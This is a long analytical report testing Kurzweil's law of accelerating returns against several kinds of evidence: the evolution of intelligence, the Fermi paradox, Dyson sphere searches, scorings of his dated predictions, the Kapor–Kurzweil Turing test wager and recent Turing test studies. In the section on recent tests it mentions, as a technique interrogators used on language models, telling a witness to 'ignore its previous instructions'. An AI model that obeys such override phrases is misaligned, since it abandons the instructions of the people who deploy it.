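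*Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007) used Jerison's data to argue the opposite. The last common ancestor of people, dolphins, hoofed animals and carnivores lived about 85 million years ago and had an EQ of about 0.2. People now have an EQ of about 8, which means it doubled every 16 million years. Hoofed animals and carnivores have an EQ of about 1, a doubling every 37 million years (this report's calculation). So the pace differed greatly even among lineages whose EQ rose, and in most lineages in the data EQ hardly rose.

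The highest EQ can rise without a drive towards intelligence. If 1,000 lineages start with the same EQ, and every million years each lineage's EQ is equally likely to rise or fall by about 10%, the highest EQ will typically be about five times the starting value after 25 million years and about 26 times after 100 million, although the typical EQ has not changed (own arithmetic). The maximum rises because the lineages spread out. A general drive would also raise the typical EQ, and eventually the lowest ones.

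Lineweaver also objects to the choice of EQ as the trait to trace. Humans have the highest EQ of any animal, so EQ is almost bound to rise along the line of our ancestors. Nose length likewise increased along the line leading to elephants, but nobody concludes from this that evolution tends towards longer noses.

A rise in average brain size would be harder to dismiss. Relative to body size, the average mammal brain has roughly doubled over the past 45 million years, possibly because natural selection favoured larger brains. But the native land mammals of South America and Australia, isolated for much of the past 60 million years, showed little increase, so whatever favoured larger brains elsewhere was apparently not a universal feature of evolution.

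### Has intelligence evolved more than once?

Biologists call it convergence when separate lineages evolve the same feature. Sabre teeth, for example, evolved both in true cats and in marsupial-like predators. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, whom The Great Story quotes, thinks convergence is so common that evolution would produce much the same outcome if it started again. Lineweaver replies that human-like intelligence is not convergent, because if it were very useful, animals on separate continents should have evolved it independently, and none did.

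He also thinks that convergence on large brains tells us little about aliens. Animals that separately evolved good eyes had been separate for only about 500 million of the roughly 4 billion years that life has existed, and they built their eyes with genes and proteins from the same ancestors. The same is true of the brains of dolphins and people, but aliens would share none of this history.

Newer research makes the case for convergence somewhat stronger. Birds and mammals last had a common ancestor about 320 million years ago, and biologists have long debated whether that ancestor already had the brain circuits behind their intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) favours separate origins. It quotes the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün as saying that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same things as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram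 one, which suggests that intelligence depends on much besides brain size. But both groups started with a head, a small brain and the same kinds of nerve cell, so two origins among vertebrates are still weak evidence about life elsewhere.

Intelligence also doesn't necessarily lead to technology. Dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years, and the octopus's ancestors separated from ours about 600 million years ago. Lineweaver points out that neither has built a radio telescope. An animal that lives underwater and has no hands may never be able to build one.

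*Homo sapiens* is the only species that has evolved human-like intelligence, but this may be weak evidence of how likely such intelligence is to evolve. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) notes that crows and other animals use tools, and that it is unclear how much human intelligence differs from theirs. The first technological species might also prevent a second from appearing or surviving. Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, points out that several preconditions of human-like intelligence appeared only within roughly the last 100 million years. If so, the absence of such intelligence before then is not evidence that it was unlikely to evolve.

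Many writers nevertheless treat the late arrival of human-like intelligence as evidence that it is hard to evolve. In *A Lonely Universe*, published in Inference, Lineweaver compares the Earth's habitable lifetime of about five billion years to a 50-minute experiment. On this scale, life appeared near the beginning, and human-like intelligence appeared about a second before the 40-minute mark. He infers that life is common and human-like intelligence is rare.

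A letter in reply to Inference points out a statistical problem with this. Suppose one evolutionary step takes 100 billion years on average and another takes 10 trillion. On most planets, neither will happen within five billion years. On the few planets where one of them does, it is about equally likely to come at any point in that period, so the average wait is about 2.5 billion years for either step (own arithmetic). Observers exist only where every necessary step happened in time, so the dates of those steps can't show which were difficult, and life's early start is poor evidence that life is common.

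### Searching for waste heat

If technological intelligence usually spreads, astronomers may be able to see the results. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that capture its light, an arrangement now called a Dyson sphere. The structures would have to release the captured energy as heat. At roughly room temperature, they would emit it as infrared radiation, strongest at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres (own arithmetic). A star with a Dyson sphere would therefore be dimmer than usual in visible light and brighter in the infrared.

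A civilisation that did this throughout a galaxy would change the galaxy's colour. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, looked for such galaxies in data from WISE, an infrared space telescope. According to Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, the search found that none of 100,000 galaxies contained a civilisation using more than 85% of the galaxy's starlight, and that only a few could contain one using more than half. If the sample is representative, fewer than about three galaxies in 100,000 have a civilisation above the 85% level, with 95% confidence (own arithmetic). The survey does not rule out civilisations that use a tenth of their galaxy's light, or any that do not release their energy as ordinary heat.

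Searches around single stars can detect smaller projects, but they produce more false alarms. *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) searched about five million stars and found seven candidates, all small red stars. Between 7% and 17% of each candidate's total light was infrared radiation that the star itself should not produce. Dust could cause this, but astronomers had not seen so much dust around ordinary stars of this type.

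Distant galaxies behind the stars turned out to be a better explanation. WISE's images at these wavelengths are blurred over 6 to 12 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), so it could not separate a star from a galaxy that appears close to it. Circles with a radius of five arcseconds around five million stars cover about 30 square degrees of sky (own arithmetic), so some of the stars should line up with a galaxy by chance.

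*Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) found radio sources near three candidates. Such stars rarely emit detectable radio waves, but galaxies with active black holes often do. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) then compared nine candidates, including some added later, with older images. In 2025 the James Webb Space Telescope, which takes much sharper images, observed two of them, D and E. From these observations, *Project Hephaistos IV* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star and that these galaxies produced the extra infrared light.

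| Candidate | Evidence of a background object | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Radio source 4.9 arcseconds away | Probably contaminated |
| B | Radio source 0.4 arcseconds away | Contaminated |
| C | Object 3.59 arcseconds away in near-infrared images | Contaminated |
| D | None in older images; galaxy found by James Webb | Explained |
| E | Marginal in older images; galaxy found by James Webb | Explained |
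| F, H, J | Marginal | Open |
| G | Radio source 5.0 arcseconds away | Probably contaminated |
| I | None in older images | Open |

Candidate D is a reason not to read much into candidate I, because older images showed nothing suspicious near D either. The searches have found no convincing Dyson sphere, but they do not show that partial ones are rare. An earlier paper in the same project set upper limits on how common these are among stars up to about 16,000 light-years away. Zackrisson and colleagues call those limits relatively weak except for spheres that cover most of the star, because dust and young stars produce similar infrared light.

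The galaxy survey is a good test for civilisations that fill their own galaxy and then stay there. At close to the speed of light, filling a galaxy like ours would take roughly 100,000 years, a tiny part of its history, so astronomers would rarely see one that was only partly filled. But the survey is a poor test of Kurzweil's version, in which the expansion continues beyond the galaxy, because the faster a civilisation spreads, the less likely anyone is to see it before it arrives. A civilisation spreading from a galaxy 100 million light-years away at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only about a million years after the first light from its expansion. At half the speed of light, it would arrive 100 million years after that light (own arithmetic).

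### Explanations for an empty sky

One confirmed discovery of older large-scale technology would refute Kurzweil's view that humanity is first, but an empty sky also fits several other explanations.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson and colleagues (2021) accept that some civilisations expand but think that they are still far away. They call civilisations loud if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy. In their model, each loud civilisation expands until it meets another. Eventually they leave no room for new civilisations like ours, which would explain why humans have appeared so early in the history of the universe.

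Astronomers can check this model's predictions. If loud civilisations expanded slowly, large altered regions should be visible in the sky. The model also limits how many quiet civilisations there can be. For example, if one quiet civilisation in a thousand becomes loud, there can be only about a thousand quiet ones for every loud one. Evidence that quiet civilisations are common would therefore mean that they almost never become loud, which would count heavily against Kurzweil's expectation that they nearly always do.

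Machines might also spread without being noticed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that civilisations using most of a galaxy's light are rare or absent, but argues that this does not rule out less visible expansion by machines. It mentions a proposal to look for alien artefacts in detailed images of the Moon. An artefact would be decisive, but a failed search would prove little because a defender could always suppose that the machines are smaller or further away.

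John Smart, who had objected that Huebner's count of innovations missed progress made by machines, proposed that advanced civilisations compute on ever smaller and denser scales, perhaps ending in something like a black hole, instead of spreading through space. This fits part of Kurzweil's law, since miniaturisation has driven much of the progress in computing. Smart's proposal also predicts that searches for galaxy-wide engineering will keep failing, but most of the alternatives predict the same thing.

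Smart's rule is difficult to defend because it must hold for almost every civilisation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) make this objection in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* to theories in which civilisations hide or destroy themselves. If there are millions of civilisations and 99% stay out of sight, tens of thousands would still be visible.

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests instead that civilisations cannot keep growing exponentially. Most estimates of the time needed to settle the galaxy are between one million and 100 million years, far less than its age of about 10 billion years, so even slow but steady expansion should have filled it by now. If the paper is right, the lack of any sign of other civilisations is evidence against the law of accelerating returns. But its explanation faces the same difficulty as Smart's, because a single civilisation that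 kept growing would fill the galaxy.

Sandberg and his colleagues argue that there may be nothing to explain. People usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy, N, with the Drake equation:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the share of those stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets for each star that has planets. The next three factors are the shares of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology. L is how many years a detectable civilisation lasts. Writers typically use a single best guess for each factor, and the product is often well above 1.

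A simplified example shows why this is misleading. Suppose that nine factors determine the chance of a civilisation at each star, and that each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor has the middle value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10^44. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few very small factors are enough to make the product tiny.

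When Sandberg and colleagues did this with their own estimates for the real equation, the average number of civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million, but the median was only 0.32. They put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Taking into account that we have seen no sign of other civilisations raises these chances to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. The highest values come from assuming that other civilisations would have settled the galaxy by now. Anyone who shares Kurzweil's view of how intelligence spreads should therefore find it likely that we are alone, so his two beliefs are at least consistent.

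In "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", most of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which life originates, which the paper varies over about 200 powers of ten. That range is based on judgement rather than measurement, but the paper's conclusion does not depend on its exact size. Even with the most optimistic published values for every other factor, the paper still finds a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

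They conclude that the rare step is probably the origin of life, so evidence that life had started independently on Mars or an icy moon would make their explanation much less convincing. It would then be harder to explain why we see no signs of other civilizations without supposing that intelligence rarely evolves or rarely spreads.

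## How dated predictions have turned out

We have seen no sign of alien civilizations, but too many theories could explain this for it to be a good test of Kurzweil's law. His predictions for particular years are easier to check because some of those years have passed. Testing a prediction against later data also gives stronger evidence than fitting a curve to data already known. Von Foerster's population curve, Modis's exponential curve and Kurzweil's forecast of when $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain all failed this kind of test.

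A correct prediction supports a theory only if it would probably have failed if a rival theory were true. In 1999, anyone who expected Moore's law to continue would have predicted smaller and faster portable computers for 2009. Suppose you give the law of accelerating returns a 10% chance of being true, and a prediction has an 80% chance of coming true under the law and 60% without it. A correct prediction should then raise that 10% to only about 13% (own arithmetic). Many correct predictions would be strong evidence if they were independent, but predictions about laptops, phones and supercomputers tend to succeed or fail together because they depend on the same chips.

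### Kurzweil's marks and other people's

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The 86% success rate that his admirers quote combines the first two groups. "Essentially correct" mostly means that he expected the prediction to come true within another year or two. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier count, in which Kurzweil divided the book into 108 predictions and accepted 102 of them.

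Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, divided the same predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to rate them on Reddit and on Less Wrong, a forum whose members discuss reasoning and AI. Eighteen people volunteered and nine finished. They used a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. According to *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, each rater worked through the statements in a different random order, so nobody could choose which ones to assess. Armstrong allowed two extra years for the predictions to come true but told the raters not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt.

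*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that the nine raters judged Kurzweil's predictions true or weakly true 42% of the time. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, could choose which statements to rate and rated more harshly. Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 raters for the book's 2019 predictions, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

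| Raters | Year predicted | Statements | True or nearly | False or nearly | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% | 12% partially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% | 11% undecided |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% | 13% undecided |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% | 10% undecided |

The raters for 2019 agreed moderately well. They rated each statement from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and the standard deviation of their answers to a statement averaged 0.97. Complete agreement would give 0, and an even spread over the five answers would give 1.4. They were unanimous on five statements, all rated false. They disagreed most about whether computing was so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was rarely an issue, which depends on how one interprets "rarely".

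### How wording moves the score

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried phones and music players in their pockets or clipped them to their clothes, citing a travel jacket with 18 pockets among his examples. A reader in 1999 would more likely have imagined computers built into the cloth. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct, but he counted the printer on a person's desk and each core of a chip as separate computers.

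Scores also depend on how the text is divided into statements. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong split this into two statements, and one of his raters marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil got half marks for a failed forecast because he had added that local roads would stay the same.

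In *Futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found 7% accurate. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, so Kurzweil did about as well as others in his profession. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones. A percentage means little unless it accounts for how difficult the predictions were. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told raters to ignore difficulty, and the statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

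Many of Kurzweil's predictions were far more specific than that, and Armstrong thought 42% was a respectable score for them. He may be right, but to know, we would need to compare it with guesses that other engineers made in 1999 about the same statements.

### Better on software than on bodies and habits

Kurzweil's best predictions concern what computers can do. In the 1980s he forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. He also expected a worldwide communications network in the 1990s. A commenter on Armstrong's results noted that machine translation and speech recognition had become good enough for everyday use shortly before 2019, roughly as Kurzweil had said. The commenter added that few people in 1999 would have expected neural networks to be in wide use, but thought Kurzweil's predictions about hardware and biology were much weaker.

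Kurzweil's medical forecasts show the weakness most clearly. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. People who gained that much would, on average, always have years left to live. But Luu points out that American life expectancy was then rising by only about 0.2 years a year, and that the increase was not accelerating. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his predicted date to about 2029.

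Predictions about daily life depend on what people want as well as on what machines can do. All five statements that Armstrong's raters unanimously rejected were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that a caller seems to be in the room. Kurzweil also expected most meetings and most teaching to take place remotely by 2019, but they did not, although video calls were cheap and common. Much of this came true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic, not because of accelerating technology.

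Some defenders say that Kurzweil is right but early. If he is always ten years early, the machine intelligence he predicted for 2029 would arrive in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he thought in 1999, it would arrive in 2059 (own arithmetic). Neither rule fits the whole record, because he was about right on chess and has repeatedly postponed his life expectancy forecast.

### Three dates for machine intelligence

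Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and that window is still open. Machines have long been better than people at chess and many other tasks, but his argument requires a machine that can improve machines without human help. METR's interviews at Anthropic suggest that AI could not yet do this in autumn 2026.

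AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) traces Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity largely to an extrapolation of hardware, combined with a guess at how much computing power would transform society. In his book, Kurzweil expected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, his estimate for all human brains combined. A year's production of computers, costing about a trillion dollars, would then have a billion times that capacity.

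If AI chips' performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, as it has recently, a trillion dollars in 2045 would buy only about twice the capacity of all human brains. At that rate, $1,000 would not buy 10^26 calculations per second until the 2090s (own arithmetic). Something people would call a singularity could still happen in 2045, but Kurzweil's calculation no longer gives a reason to expect it that year.

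### A $20,000 bet

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has an unusually clear test. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with people and machines they can't see and try to tell which are which. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The page for the bet, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), *Bet 1*, listed no winner in April 2026.

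Kurzweil (2002) sets out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each spend two hours with each of four candidates, a computer and three people. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Even a perfect imitation of a person could fail. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart, ranked them at random and called the lowest-ranked one the machine, the computer would pass a trial 56% of the time. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't say how many the computer must pass. It would have a 92% chance of passing at least one of three and an 18% chance of passing all three (own arithmetic). A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third will have to decide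 how many passes are required, and its decision could determine who wins.

Kurzweil has been strict about early claims of success but more lenient about his own deadline. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, he found it lacking and said he expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In a film he made, a computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepted that he would lose his bet in that case, but argued that his vision would still be "essentially correct" because his critics expected the test to take centuries, if a machine ever passed.

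### What recent Turing tests found

Language models now pass easier versions of the Turing test. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants talked for five minutes with a person or a machine. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans to be human 67% of the time.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used Turing's harder design, in which each interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the person. They analysed 1,023 five-minute games among 284 participants. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators judged it to be the human in 73% of its games. Without that role, they chose it in only 36%. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%, so they were not just guessing.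 UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that a later replication with 15-minute conversations also produced passes.

In the Finnish study *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected that ChatGPT 5.2 would not pass as human because its training data contain far less Finnish than English. But only 17 of the 36 judges correctly identified the human, while 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, which made them less accurate. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, since the 33 firm verdicts are compatible with a true accuracy of about 35% to 69% (own arithmetic). Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each.

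Speech is still harder to fake than text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that talk aloud, and human judges were correct about 73% of the time. The wager allows only text, so this result doesn't count in Kapor's favor.

The wager's judges will have two hours with each candidate, while the median game in the 2025 study had eight messages. Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, objects that a machine might fool ordinary people but not a trained judge. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) cites some evidence that experienced judges do better, although Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from knowing more about language models. Technique seems to matter more. Their most accurate interrogators said something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few people tried either approach. A judge with two hours and some preparation would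 almost certainly try them.

Passing the test also may not show that a machine is as capable as a person. Bergen told his university that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by showing knowledge, and that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". Kurzweil could therefore win the bet with a machine that imitates people well but can't do most of their jobs, or lose it because a machine that does most jobs better than people is still recognizable as a machine in conversation.

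### 2029 beside other forecasts

Current forecasts of human-level AI range from the late 2020s to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters define it differently. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has two questions on the subject. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

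| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a text Turing test, a language-puzzle test and a school mathematics exam, and masters an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
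| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

The institute's dates are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, and its experts gave that an 80% chance. This implies only about a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050 (own arithmetic). The institute has also warned that, judging by recent benchmark results, its typical expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

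Kurzweil's date of 2029 falls between the two Metaculus dates. The second Metaculus question requires a conversation as long as the wager's, but also a robot, which Kurzweil doesn't need to win the wager. The AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, relies partly on METR's time horizon, which it estimated in April 2026 was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Its dates therefore depend on whether that trend lasts and on how long the horizon must be to count as human-level.

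### The right date for the wrong reason

If a computer wins the bet for Kurzweil in 2029, he will have been right about a date that many people thought absurd. But his computing curve was already about 570 times too high by 2025. AI companies made up for much of the shortfall by spending far more than $1,000. They also trained neural networks on huge amounts of text, whereas Kurzweil had expected programmers to learn to build an intelligent machine by reverse-engineering the brain. A win would be good evidence against Kapor's view, but it would not show that growth in computing is double exponential, because plain exponential growth and very large budgets could produce the same machine.

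The predicted date could also have been wrong even if the law was right. If performance per dollar had followed Kurzweil's curve exactly, $1,000 would have bought his estimate of a brain's computing power in 2023, but human-level AI might still have needed a thousand times more computing power than he thought, or software that nobody knew how to write. A government ban on training large models could delay it too, even if chips kept improving ever faster.
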